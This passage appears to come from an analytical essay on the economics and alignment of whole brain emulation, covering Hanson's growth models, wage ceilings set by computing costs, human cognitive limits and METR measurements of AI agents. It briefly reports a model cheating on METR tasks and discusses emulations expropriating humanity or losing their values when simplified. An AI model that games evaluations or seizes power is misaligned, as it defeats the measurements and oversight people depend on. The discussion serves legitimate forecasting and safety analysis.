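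Copying also spreads the cost of training. In his 2016 book *The Age of Em*, Hanson proposes training one emulation, or "em", for a job and copying it a million times. Training that cost $10 million would then add $10 to the cost of each copy. In his 1994 article, Hanson expected sellers to charge more than the running cost to recover this investment, as software companies do. Wages might therefore stay above the cost of hardware in trades where one family of copies controls the training.

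Ordinary people would lose most of their wages, but Hanson expects total wealth to rise, so people who owned enough capital could stop working and still get richer. That depends on emulations respecting human property. The economist Bryan Caplan, in an exchange with Hanson on Econlib (2016), calculates that if each generation of emulations had a 0.5% chance of expropriating humanity, the chance of expropriation within one human year would be about 40%, which implies roughly 100 generations a year. Hanson replied that he had offered only a reasonable hope.

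### Hanson's growth model

In 2001, Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, put machine workers into a standard model of economic growth:

$$Y = A\,L^{\alpha}K^{\beta}M^{\gamma}, \qquad L = H + U$$

Here $Y$ is output, $A$ is the general level of technology, $M$ is ordinary computers and $K$ is all other capital, such as factories and education. Labour $L$ is the sum of human workers $H$ and machine workers $U$. The exponents measure how strongly output responds to each input. $M$ multiplies $L$, so more ordinary computers make workers more valuable. A machine worker can replace a human worker because $U$ is added to $H$.

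The yearly cost of owning a computer with price $P$ is $(I + d)P$, where $I$ is the interest rate and $d$ is the rate at which computer prices fall. If interest is 5% and prices halve every two years, a machine worker whose hardware costs $100,000 must earn about $40,000 a year. While human wages are below this amount, nobody builds machine workers, and wages rise with output per person. Once investors start building them, competition holds human wages at the machine's yearly cost, so wages halve every two years.

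If $g_A$ and $g_H$ are the growth rates of technology and the human population, output grows at

$$g_Y = \frac{g_A + \tilde\alpha\, g_H + \tilde\gamma\, d}{1 - \beta - \tilde\gamma}$$

Before machine workers arrive, $\tilde\alpha = \alpha$ and $\tilde\gamma = \gamma$. Afterwards $\tilde\alpha = 0$ and $\tilde\gamma = \alpha + \gamma$, because labour has become something that factories produce. Hanson sets $\alpha = 0.25$, $\beta = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.02$, with technology growing at 1% a year and the population at 1.5%:

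$$\text{before: } \frac{0.01 + 0.25 \times 0.015 + 0.02 \times 0.347}{0.48} \approx 4.3\% \qquad \text{after: } \frac{0.01 + 0.27 \times 0.347}{0.23} \approx 45\%$$

Output would double every 18 months instead of every 16 years. This result depends heavily on how fast hardware prices fall. A halving of prices every two years is close to the supercomputer trend since 2008, but memory, which limits emulations more, has fallen in price more slowly. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, reproduce data showing that microprocessor performance per dollar improved 48% a year from 1994 to 2004 but only 8% a year from 2008 to 2013. The table puts these slower rates into Hanson's formula.

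| Assumption | Growth before machine workers | Growth after | Doubling time after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson's main case | 4.3% | 45% | 18 months |
| Same, but some jobs stay exclusively human (5% share) | 4.3% | 31% | 27 months |
| Hardware per dollar improves 19% a year (memory) | 3.6% | 25% | 34 months |
| Hardware per dollar improves 8% a year | 3.2% | 13% | 5 years |

Hanson also tried a version in which machines take over gradually, starting with the jobs where people's advantage is smallest. The takeover could still be quick. In one example, machines go from doing a quarter of job types to three quarters in four years.

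In another version, technology improves with experience. Reducing the human labour exponent from 0.25 to 0.241 then cuts the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months, and reducing it to 0.24 eliminates steady growth. A model this sensitive is weak evidence for any particular growth rate. *The Age of Em* suggests the economy might double every few weeks, far faster than in any case in the table.

### Disposable copies and superorganisms

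*Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) describes a further gain in productivity. An owner could save an emulation's state when it is rested and working well, start a copy from that state for each short task, and delete the copy when the task is done. For longer jobs, the emulation would first learn the background, and the owner would save a new state to copy from. Shulman thinks this could multiply output severalfold on tasks that take under an hour, because the copies would not lose productivity to fatigue, boredom and sleep as people do.

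Even a threefold gain would only cut the price of an emulation's work from $19,000–57,000 per human-equivalent hour to about $6,000–19,000. Resetting would also take more than three minutes, assuming 2 petabytes of brain data load at 10 terabytes per second, so the method would suit hour-long tasks better than five-minute ones.

Few people would agree to deletion after every task. Shulman calls a group of related emulations a "superorganism" if its members willingly sacrifice themselves for shared aims. He thinks some people already hold views that would allow such sacrifice. In one survey, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Someone with a similar view might regard deletion as no worse than forgetting an evening. Shulman expects superorganisms to outbid more self-interested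 emulations for hardware in a competitive market.

Copies in a superorganism would also have unusually good reasons to trust one another. They start from the same saved state, so they have the same initial motives. An owner could examine one version with psychological tests and staged situations, inspect its software, and apply the results to every other copy. Deleting copies after a short time would stop experience from changing their loyalties. Shulman suggests that rival countries could enforce treaties with joint inspection teams, with each country contributing copies of its own trusted emulation.

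Hanson disagreed in *Shulman On Superorgs*. He thinks contracts and property rights would provide most of the same benefits, since an emulation can agree, before being copied, that the copy's life will end when it can no longer pay for hardware. Resetting copies also discards what they have learned, and merging the skills of copies that have adapted to different jobs may be hard. He expects copies with the same training to cooperate somewhat better than strangers, but sees no reason for them to form groups large enough to run the world.

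Superorganisms would give emulations an advantage over human workers, but a much smaller one over engineered AI. A company can already start a language model from the same weights for every task and discard the conversation afterwards, without needing a volunteer. The remaining advantage would be the character of the person copied, but competition could weaken it. Shulman warns that owners might have to adopt changes that make emulations more productive at some risk of insanity or altered values.

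### The cheapest machine worker

Hanson's growth model does not mention brains. Its $U$ stands for any machine that can replace a worker, and investors will build whichever kind is cheapest. With two kinds, the price of an hour's work cannot stay above

$$\min(c_{\text{emulation}},\ c_{\text{engineered AI}})$$

where each $c$ is the cost of a human-equivalent hour. For work that engineered AI can do, the current figures are at least $19,000 for an emulation and about $54 for AI with failed attempts and human checking. The model then predicts falling wages and rapid growth without a single emulation.

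Hanson's 1994 argument starts from the assumption that AI is hard to design, and he wrote that the upload era would end if human-level AI became available at competitive hardware costs. In Scientific American's *When Simulations Replace Reality*, he defined the "age of em" as beginning when emulations are cheap enough to displace humans in almost all jobs.

His early assumptions about hardware were also favourable. To illustrate how small an emulation's body might be, he supposed that its brain needed $10^{15}$ instructions per second and $10^{15}$ bits of fast memory. That much memory is 125 terabytes, which would take about 1,560 H100s and cost $4,300 an hour at late-2026 rents. Even this far simpler emulation would be too expensive to start the cycle of copying and falling wages unless the same hardware could run it at more than 20 times human speed.

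### Wages tied to the computing that replaces a person

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, gives a recent model of an economy where AI can do every kind of work but computing hardware is limited. Pascual Restrepo is an economist at Yale and sits on an advisory council at Anthropic. The amount completed of any type of work $\omega$ is

$$X(\omega) = L(\omega) + \frac{Q(\omega)}{\alpha(\omega)}$$

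where $L$ is human labour, $Q$ is the computing power assigned to the work and $\alpha$ is how much of it replaces one person. (This $\alpha$ is unrelated to Hanson's.) In the long run, a person's wage cannot exceed the value of the computing needed to do their job. If AI needs ten H100s for an hour to do a bookkeeper's hour of work, and each rents for $2.74, then the bookkeeper's wage cannot stay above about $27.

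Restrepo's results depend on machines being able to do every job with a finite amount of computing. A good enough emulation would guarantee this for mental work, even if nobody found another way to automate some of it. Emulation would then set a different ceiling on wages for the work that couldn't be automated otherwise. That ceiling would be at least $19,000 an hour, so people doing that work could receive enormous raises before an employer replaced them with emulations.

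Restrepo divides work into two categories. Bottleneck work, such as producing energy, must expand as the economy grows, or it becomes impossibly expensive. The economy can keep growing without an expansion of supplementary work, which may include hospitality and the arts. As computing grows, AI eventually does some of every kind of bottleneck work, output grows in proportion to computing, and labour's share of income falls towards zero. If AI also does scientific research, growth is faster. Growth can continue without people or emulations.

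Even if AI could already do everything, computing capacity could take years to match that of all humans. Restrepo treats a person as equivalent to $10^{15}$ to $10^{18}$ FLOP/s, so 8 billion people equal $8 \times 10^{24}$ to $8 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP/s. The 40 million H100-equivalents forecast for the end of 2026 have a peak capacity of about $4 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP/s. If capacity kept growing 2.6-fold a year, it would match the human total in about 5.5 to 13 years. The conversion is crude, since an AI may need far more or less computing than a brain for a given job.

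Restrepo argues that workers as a group would still earn more than they did before any automation, because otherwise some of them could move to a zone without AI and produce what they used to. Thompson and colleagues are less confident. They point out that workers today start from a partly automated economy, and that wages have fallen in the past when machines mainly took over workers' most expert tasks. The owners of AI might also gain enough political power to avoid paying workers what their work is worth. Restrepo accepts that his argument fails if the zone needs other scarce resources. Emulations would always need such resources, because they run on the same chips as the AI.

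Wages could also rise indefinitely if machines never became perfect substitutes for people. *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages*, a forum post, describes economies that can run without workers but in which workers still make capital more productive. One such economy has output $K + \sqrt{KL}$, where $K$ is capital and $L$ is labour. Increasing capital per worker from 100 to 10,000 raises the wage from 5 to 50, while labour's share of income falls from 4.5% to 0.5%. This could happen if customers prefer human athletes or waiters, though they might not feel the same about emulations.

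### Why comparative advantage does not protect an emulation

According to a standard economic argument, a worker can keep a job even if a rival is better at everything, because two producers gain from trade if each does the work for which it gives up the least other output. In *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, Benzell and Fradkin discuss Restrepo's paper using a common version of this argument, in which AI might trade with people as people might trade with ants.

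Suppose a cluster of chips running AI can produce 100 translations or 10 legal briefs in an hour, and a person can produce one translation or half a brief. The AI gives up ten translations for each brief and the person gives up two, so the person should write briefs. The cluster would need a twentieth of an hour to write half a brief. If it rents for $200 an hour, the person can earn up to $10 an hour. If AI became twice as fast at briefs and the rent stayed the same, that limit would fall to $5.

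An emulation is in a worse position than a person because it runs on the cluster, while hiring a person leaves the chips free for other work. Running an emulation that writes half a brief an hour means giving up the ten briefs that AI could have written. Under comparative advantage, there is work for workers who already exist and cannot be turned into something more productive, but an emulation's owner can delete it and load a language model instead. The emulation is therefore worth running only if it produces more value per chip-hour than any other software could.

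Better AI could therefore hurt emulations both by lowering the price of their work and by raising the rent on their hardware. In Restrepo's model, the value of computing can jump when AI becomes able to do a new kind of work. Cheaper chips would not solve the problem because they would also make AI cheaper.

Emulations would not gain much from work that nobody automates either. Fortune (2026) reported Restrepo's paper as arguing that most human work won't be automated because it isn't important enough, but Restrepo writes only that much of today's work "may never be automated". In the model, people keep this work because their wages are too low to justify using chips instead. An emulation would also need chips, probably many more than machine-learning AI would.

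### A job that an emulation could keep

An emulation could still win a job if mistakes and delays cost much more than the hardware. For example, a chemical plant might be shut down by an unusual fault, losing $50,000 of production an hour, and a wrong diagnosis would cause a $10 million accident. The plant could consult an emulation of an experienced engineer, a living engineer with the same skills, or an AI. The engineer and the emulation each need ten hours of thinking, but the emulation runs at 3.6 times human speed. The AI answers in 15 minutes but has a 5% chance of a serious mistake, compared with 0.5% for each of the other two. All these numbers are invented except the emulation's speed and hourly price and the engineer's $200 wage.

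| Cost | Emulation | Living engineer | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing the work | $190,000 | $2,000 | Under $100 |
| Lost production | $140,000 | $500,000 | $12,500 |
| Expected cost of a mistake | $50,000 | $50,000 | $500,000 |
| Total | $380,000 | $552,000 | About $512,500 |

The emulation is the best choice even at $19,000 per subjective hour, but small changes would make another option better. If the AI's chance of a serious mistake fell below about 3.7%, the AI would be cheaper. If an engineer spent two hours checking the AI's answer and caught half of its mistakes, the total cost would fall to about $363,000. Ten engineers who could divide the work perfectly would finish in an hour for about $102,000.

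The emulation also has to be available at short notice, and the plant would need to rent the 25,000 H100s for only three hours, because reserving them for a year would cost about $600 million. If creating the emulation cost $10 billion, recovering that at a saving of $132,500 per job over the AI would take about 75,000 such jobs, even if the emulation's owner kept the entire saving.

### Hanson's later case for emulations

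Hanson still expects emulations to matter. In *How Does Brain Code Differ?* he argues that brain code will compete with written software on nearly equal terms once it can run on artificial hardware. Computers have an advantage over people partly because chips improve and brains don't. Emulations would remove that advantage and might win back work that people had lost to machines.

He has also argued that old technologies often survive long after new ones arrive where uses are varied, as wood has alongside steel. Mental work is extremely varied, so neither kind of software has to win everywhere. He thinks the brain's skills are unusually well integrated, while engineers build software from separate modules that are quicker to write but become obsolete sooner. He believes much of his analysis would still apply even if emulations earned only a tenth of the world's income.

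Access to the same chips helps emulations only if they use those chips about as well as other software does, and an emulation needs over a thousand times as many chips as one copy of a frontier language model. Wood has survived as a building material because it is cheap and works well in many buildings, but emulations would have to find jobs where the brain's integration is worth paying hundreds of times more. Large language models have also weakened Hanson's picture of AI as software that people write piece by piece, since training gives a single network a wide range of skills.

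He was also confident because he expected AI to advance slowly. In a talk on *The Age of Em*, he reported that experienced AI researchers thought their fields had covered only 5–10% of the distance to human abilities in 20 years. At that rate, human-level AI would be two to four centuries away. If engineered AI does most mental work before the first emulation runs, wages will already have fallen towards the price of AI when emulations enter the market.

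Caplan also objects, in his Econlib assessment of the book, that Hanson tacitly treats emulations as fully human and spends only about 2% of the text on biological people. He asks why the emulations' creators would not use threats such as hunger to make them work. Harsh treatment might force an emulation to accept a lower standard of living, but it would not reduce the rent on its chips, which is nearly all of its cost at 2026 prices.

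## Human performance studies: the limits and strengths an emulation would inherit

The prices so far are for an hour of an emulation's time, but how much work gets done in that hour depends on the brain that was copied. A faithful copy would follow one line of thought at a time, tire, forget and age, as the original did. It would also keep the person's judgement and ability to learn. Its owner could relieve some of these limits in ways unavailable to employers of living people, but most of the remedies are expensive, and some would erase what the emulation had learned.

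### Ten bits per second

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that human behaviour carries about 10 bits of information per second. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. The estimate counts only choices that change the result of a task. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that which key a typist presses counts, but how hard they press it does not.

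An expert typist produces 120 words a minute, or about 10 characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits per second. People take in information at a similar rate. A champion at solving Rubik's cubes blindfolded studied the cube for 5.5 seconds before starting. The cube has about $2^{65}$ arrangements, so he took in 65 bits at roughly 12 bits per second.

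| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits for five minutes | 4.9 |
| Pressing the key that matches a light | About 5 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Listening to English | About 13 |
| Memorising a shuffled pack of cards | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Speaking, across 17 languages | 39 |
| Recognising objects | 30–50 |

"Ten" is therefore a round figure for a range from about 5 to 50. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight", but said that unconscious processes such as walking might have much higher rates, according to Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025). Higher unconscious rates would matter little for office work, which is mostly conscious.

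By the same measure, a language model that writes 100 tokens a second, at about four characters each, produces 400 bits per second. An emulation running at 3.6 times human speed, the fastest rate calculated earlier for a moderately pruned brain, would type 36 bits per second. This measure doesn't account for quality, since a judge may spend weeks on a verdict that carries one bit. But for drafting or translating large amounts of text, the emulation would be much slower. To match the model's rate, it would have to run at 40 times human speed, which would take about eleven times as many chips.

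Connecting the emulation directly to a database would not help much either. Zheng and Meister predict that even a person with a brain implant would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second, because the speed of thought, not of finger movement, sets the limit. People also think serially. Chess grandmasters consider possible moves one after another, although examining them all at once would be a great advantage.

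Copies can think in parallel where one brain cannot. Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, discusses a formula from computing, Amdahl's law, for how much this saves. If a fraction $f$ of a job can be divided among $n$ workers, the job finishes faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/n}$$

With ten copies and a job that is 80% divisible, the speedup is about 3.6 times. If all ten copies occupy their hardware until the job ends, the job costs 2.8 times as much as it would with one copy. The formula also leaves out the time copies spend explaining their results to one another, at the speed of human speech or reading.

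### Holding a few things in mind

Working memory is the small amount of information that a person can keep available while thinking. *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity* recounts that George Miller put its capacity at about seven items and Nelson Cowan at about four "chunks", or meaningful groups. The number depends on the material. People can recall around eight digits or nearly six concrete words, but only four or five colours and one or two shaded cubes.

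Chen and Cowan tested the limit on working memory with lists of single words and of word pairs that participants had already learned. When participants could not silently rehearse the list, they recalled about three chunks, whether each chunk was a word or a pair, according to *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes*. Someone who knows the pairs can therefore hold twice as many words. Experts can work with complicated material partly because years of practice have given them larger chunks, and an emulation of an expert would keep those chunks.

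Running the emulation faster would not increase the number of chunks it could hold in working memory, because it would both rehearse and forget faster. Every copy would have the same capacity. Written notes and software would help, but office workers already have those.

Sotala suggests that extra parallel hardware might give a digital mind something like a larger working memory, letting it pursue several trains of thought, but someone would first have to find out what to enlarge. *Modelling Working Memory Capacity* describes a growing consensus that attention sets the limit, but researchers still disagree about how to define and measure it. An AI agent has far more text immediately available than a person does. The bug-fixing agent in the earlier example ends its job with about 120,000 tokens of instructions, code and past work in its input, though a model may not use all of it well.

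### Sleep, training and age

Van Dongen and colleagues (2003), in *The Cumulative Cost of Additional Wakefulness*, assigned 48 healthy adults to four, six or eight hours in bed a night for two weeks, or to three days without sleep. By the end, those limited to six hours or less performed as badly on some tests as people who had gone up to two nights without sleep. They were largely unaware of how much their performance had declined.

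An emulation that needs normal sleep would be expensive to keep, because its synapses occupy memory while it sleeps. At $19,000 to $57,000 per subjective hour, an emulation that sleeps eight hours a day would cost $28,500 to $85,500 per waking hour. If it also needs leisure and works only eight hours a day, it would cost $57,000 to $171,000 per working hour.

Restoring an emulation to a saved, rested state, as Shulman proposed, avoids most of this expense, but the emulation forgets anything it has learned since the save and keeps only its written notes. The method suits a series of unrelated tasks much better than a research project, where a worker needs to remember why yesterday's idea failed.

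Sotala also mentions editing the emulated brain to remove the effects of boredom and fatigue. Engineers could test changes on thousands of copies over a long period and delete the ones that went wrong. Testing a thousand copies for a 40-hour week would cost $760 million to $2.3 billion at the same prices, and a week might be too short to reveal personality changes. The edits might also alter the person's values, which is a separate problem. A frozen emulation might tire less even without editing if some tiredness comes from processes that its model omits, but nobody has tested this.

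Copying has a clearer advantage in training, because it saves the two or even three decades that, according to Sotala, people usually need before they can do productive work. The choice of person to copy matters, because practice alone explains little of the variation in performance. Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald (2014) combined earlier studies in *Deliberate Practice and Performance in Music, Games, Sports, Education, and Professions* and found that differences in practice accounted for 26% of the variation in performance in games, 21% in music and less than 1% in professions. The figure for professions may be low partly because professional skill is hard to measure, but an owner would still do better to scan someone outstanding than to train someone ordinary.

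An emulation would need as many subjective hours as a person to learn a new profession. For a profession that takes 10,000 hours of practice, the hardware would cost $190 million at 3.6 times human speed, and the training would last 116 days without breaks. At 1.2 times human speed, it would cost $570 million and take almost a year. Sotala imagines minds sharing skills as separate modules, which would avoid repeating the training. But a skill depends on the particular wiring of the brain that learned it, so transferring it to a different person's emulation could be much harder than copying a file.

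An emulation running faster than a human brain would reach the age of cognitive decline in fewer calendar years. *When Does Age-Related Cognitive Decline Begin?* (Salthouse, 2009) concluded that some mental abilities start declining in healthy, educated adults in their 20s and 30s. The evidence came mostly from comparing people of different ages. Studies that retest the same people often find a later decline, partly because practice improves their scores. Knowledge, such as vocabulary, keeps growing until around 60, which helps explain why many people do their best work well after their reasoning has begun to slow.

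An emulation scanned at 30 and run at 3.6 times human speed would have the experience of a 66-year-old after ten years. Modellers could leave out the diseases and cell deaths of an ageing brain. However, Hanson argues in *The Age of Em* that minds also grow less flexible as they accumulate experience, much as old software becomes harder to change, so an emulation would eventually have to retire even on perfect hardware. Its owner could go back to a younger saved copy but would lose all the experience gained since then. Nobody knows how much of human ageing comes from worn tissue, which would disappear in software, and how much comes from a lifetime of learning, which would not.

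### What AI agents can finish

Engineered AI has different weaknesses. In February 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 14.5 hours for 50% success, but only 1 hour 3 minutes for 80%.

That gap is wider than a steady risk of failure would produce. If an agent had the same chance of failing in every minute of work, its 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon, or 4.7 hours in this case. The measured 80% horizon is less than a quarter of that, which suggests that the model fails some fairly short tasks while completing other very long ones. A buyer may not know in advance which tasks it will fail. A project that depends on ten separate one-hour tasks, each with an 80% chance of success, has about an 11% chance of succeeding if nobody corrects the failures.

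The longer horizons are also very uncertain. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gives a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In January she had predicted that the best horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March she thought this much too low. Only 5 of METR's 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, and METR's staff had estimated rather than measured the human times for many of the longest.

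Cheating makes measurement harder still. METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at about 11 hours when it counted runs with cheating as failures, 71 hours when it excluded them, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these estimates reliable.

The time people take on a task is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results from 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. Increasing the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

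Real work may be harder than the tests. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares forecasts based on METR's data with OpenAI's internal figures. Between June and October 2026, the length of research tasks that OpenAI's systems completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly than the forecasts implied. Naam attributes the gap to the tests' bias toward tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong.

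AI is already speeding up research. METR studied the use of AI at Anthropic and estimated that the company's AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing research and development. The published version of the study omits some of the findings behind METR's conclusions, so outsiders cannot fully check them.

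### Learning and judgement

People learn from little data. In *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction*, Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum (2015) showed people one handwritten character from an unfamiliar alphabet and asked them to find another example of it among 20 characters. People chose wrongly only 4.5% of the time. But a program designed for the task and trained on other alphabets was wrong 3.3% of the time, so brains were not unique in this ability even in 2015.

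The difference is clearer over a whole education. Someone who heard speech at 160 words a minute for 16 hours a day would hear about 1.1 billion words in 20 years, and most people hear far fewer. Developers train language models on trillions of words, at least a thousand times as many, though people also learn by seeing and handling things. This gap matters less to an employer than its size suggests, because the AI company pays for that training once and the finished model can often pick up a new rule or format from a few examples in a request. An emulation would have the advantage in jobs that differ greatly from anything in the training data and offer few examples to learn from.

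Learning on the job separates people from current AI more clearly. A language model's weights stay fixed while it works, so an agent has to rely on notes to remember last month. At the typist's 10 bits per second, a year of waking life holds as much information as 42 million words. A computer can easily store that much text, but that is nearly 500 times as much as the bug-fixing agent works with at once. The agent therefore has to search its notes, and it can find only what it wrote down.

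Only an emulation that learns would keep this advantage, and that version needs the most memory. A frozen emulation would be at a disadvantage to a language model with notes unless it also kept notes.

Of the human strengths an emulation would inherit, judgement on vague problems has the best recent evidence. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes longer and more open-ended work than its earlier tests. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, describes two of the new tasks. In one, models designed tests of AI ability, and METR's researchers found none of them useful. In the other, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

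The usual explanation is that developers improve models by rewarding correct answers. This works well for code and mathematics, where a computer can check the result, but it may take years to find out whether a research direction is good. If that explanation is right, judgement will improve more slowly than coding, though developers might find other ways to train it. For now, an employer with a problem that needs judgement can hire a person, who has the same judgement as an emulation would and costs far less.

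### Whether the brain is a good design for office work

Zheng and Meister suggest that the first nervous systems steered animals towards food and away from danger. An animal can move in only one direction at a time, so it never needs to decide between more than one set of routes at once. Human thought may have reused this machinery and kept its restriction to a single path.

The brain also seems much larger than its slow output requires. A simulated circuit of 2,000 neurons reproduced many features of how monkeys make simple decisions. AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, sorted photographs into 1,000 categories with 650,000 artificial neurons, as many as there are in a few square millimetres of cortex. An emulation's owner would have to pay to simulate all 86 billion neurons, including those that control breathing and balance.

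The mismatch is even bigger for storage. Zheng and Meister estimate that the brain's synapses can hold about 50 terabytes. A person who absorbed 10 bits every second for 100 years, without sleeping, would take in only 4 gigabytes, and the genome adds less than one. If they are right, the synapses can hold about 10,000 times as much information as a person could inherit and learn in a lifetime. An engineer designing a system from scratch might store the same knowledge in far less memory.

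This calculation is less certain than the speed measurements because it assumes that only what a person consciously takes in shapes the synapses. Sauerbrei's point about unconscious processes applies here. Still, filling 50 terabytes in a century would take about 127,000 bits per second, so unconscious learning would have to be more than 10,000 times faster than conscious learning.

Other evidence suggests that the brain wastes very little. Zheng and Meister doubt that unreliable or duplicated cells explain why it needs so many neurons. A single fibre in the optic nerve can signal the time of an event to within a millisecond, and each point in a primate's visual field has only one retinal neuron of each type, with very little overlap. *Efficient coding predicts synaptic conductance* models how strongly synapses pass current and finds that information per unit of energy peaks at about the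 strength found in nature. It presents this as part of a general principle that neurons in the central nervous system maximise bits per joule.

Both arguments can be correct, because they concern different kinds of efficiency. Saving energy mattered greatly to animals that had to find their own food, but electricity is a very small part of an emulation's cost. A design that uses trillions of slow, low-power synapses therefore suits living tissue much better than rented chips. An emulation running on those chips would also lose the brain's low energy use.

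## Simplification: whether a cheaper emulation keeps its alignment advantage

A detailed emulation would be far too expensive for ordinary work, so its best remaining market is work where trust matters more than price. Its appeal there is its claimed alignment advantage, which is that it starts with human values because it copies a human. Simplifying the brain model could make an emulation cheaper but might also remove those values.

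### What an emulation is supposed to inherit

Part of the claim concerns human motives in general. People have long experience of predicting what other people want and how they react to rewards, threats and flattery. Salamon's *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?* proposes using existing psychology to choose whom to emulate and to design institutions that give emulations good reasons to behave well. It also reports an informal poll at a 2009 workshop, in which the vast majority of participants thought emulation would make the arrival of AGI safer.

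The claim can also be about one person, since a project could pick someone with decades of good conduct and a faithful copy would keep that character. Salamon adds in her talk on emulation as a platform that an owner could test the copy repeatedly from one saved state to find a narrow role that suits the person.

In either version, the makers of an emulation would copy whatever makes a person decent, without needing to understand it or write it down. Developers of engineered AI have to describe or reward good behaviour, and can get this wrong.

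Salamon's strongest argument is that fast emulations would give the leading project more time to work on safety. If the project is four years ahead of its rivals and its emulations run a thousand times faster than people, it has 4,000 subjective years for that work. At the 1.2 to 3.6 times human speed calculated earlier, the same lead provides only about 5 to 14 subjective years.

### Reasons to doubt a copied person

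*Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's summary of part of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, lists the objection that humans are often not very nice. Carefully choosing whom to emulate would help, but a candidate's good record comes from a life with colleagues, laws and limited power. No candidate has been tested in the conditions an emulation might face, such as waking up without a body, alongside copies of itself, and knowing that its owner can pause or delete it.

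Some of the change might be manageable. Byrnes (2023), in *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective*, points out that an adult brain has learned to control a particular body in the real world and may be badly suited to a different one. But people do adapt to paralysis and the removal of glands, he adds, so the mismatch may cause delay rather than failure. It is harder to prepare an emulated person for a gain in power. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* warns that an emulated person who improved their own mind could damage their values by accident or be corrupted by their new abilities.

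The LessWrong essay that priced emulation at $40,000 an hour questions whether a human copy would be more trustworthy than an AI. By the time an emulation exists, developers will have spent far more effort testing language models and examining their internal states than on emulations. An emulation's owner could also read the state of every simulated neuron, but would have less practice interpreting it.

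Making an emulation more capable would further weaken the case for its alignment advantage. Salamon warns that edited brains "can become inhuman fast". Even small biochemical changes alter personality, according to the essay, so a large increase in intelligence would be a much bigger risk.

Bostrom's chapter also contains the objection most relevant to price, which is that an emulation might have to be a more faithful copy to inherit human values than to do useful work. If so, some cheap emulations could do a job well without keeping the values of the person they came from, and a customer who looked only at the work would not notice.

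### Savings in order of what they discard

The table ranks the possible simplifications by how much of the brain's causal structure they remove. Ranking them by money saved would give a different order.

| Saving | What it discards | How to look for damage |
|---|---|---|
| Event-driven updates and lower precision | Only small numerical errors, if the equations stay the same | Run the fast and exact versions on the same inputs |
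| Fewer compartments and simpler synapses | Some of the ways a cell responds to its inputs | Compare with living cells, then with whole animals |
| Pruning weak synapses | Half to nine-tenths of the connections | Ask about old memories and present rare situations |
| Freezing plasticity | Learning and lasting memory | Extend the test from seconds to hours |
| Distilling brain regions | The cells inside each region | Replace one region at a time in a full emulation |
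| Distilling behaviour alone | The brain's internal causes | Present situations unlike any in the training data |

Engineering savings are the safest because a programmer can check the faster version against the slower version of the same model. Brain activity is probably chaotic, so the two versions would diverge anyway. The test is whether they differ more than two runs of the slower version with slightly different noise. Learning needs separate, longer checks because of the rounding problem described earlier.

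Simplified models of neurons and synapses need to be checked against real ones. Researchers can compare a model cell with a living one over milliseconds, but a good match shows only that the model preserves the cell's quick responses. To test whether an emulation keeps a whole animal's temperament, they would have to record an individual animal, scan its brain and compare the emulation with the recordings. Zanichelli and colleagues find that, in every species they cover, even the longest recordings of brain activity are at least 100 to 1,000 times shorter than the animal's life. They deliberately leave out the question of whether an emulation preserves personality.

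Pruning deletes weak synapses, some of which may be important. A person may rarely use the connections behind an old promise or a reluctance to cheat, so a test of everyday conversation would not detect their loss. If one decision in a thousand depends on conscience, a pruned copy with no conscience could still agree with the original 99.9% of the time. Developers who compress a language model and check only its average score face the same problem, so they also need tests aimed at the behaviour they want to keep.

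Freezing an emulation helps safety because its long-term values cannot drift, and an owner can test one saved state thoroughly and start every job from it. But a frozen copy may not behave like a person for long. The essay predicts that plausible behaviour would last seconds or minutes, and the post on net harm guesses that a "one-minute-human" would be about as useful as a modern language model. A frozen copy also could not learn from a mistake or change its mind after a week's thought, and supporters of emulation often want a trusted person for that kind of slow judgement.

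### What drugs and genes suggest about small errors

Nobody can yet simplify a human emulation and see what happens to its character. Drugs and genetic differences are the closest natural experiments, because they change a brain's chemistry while leaving most of its wiring unchanged.

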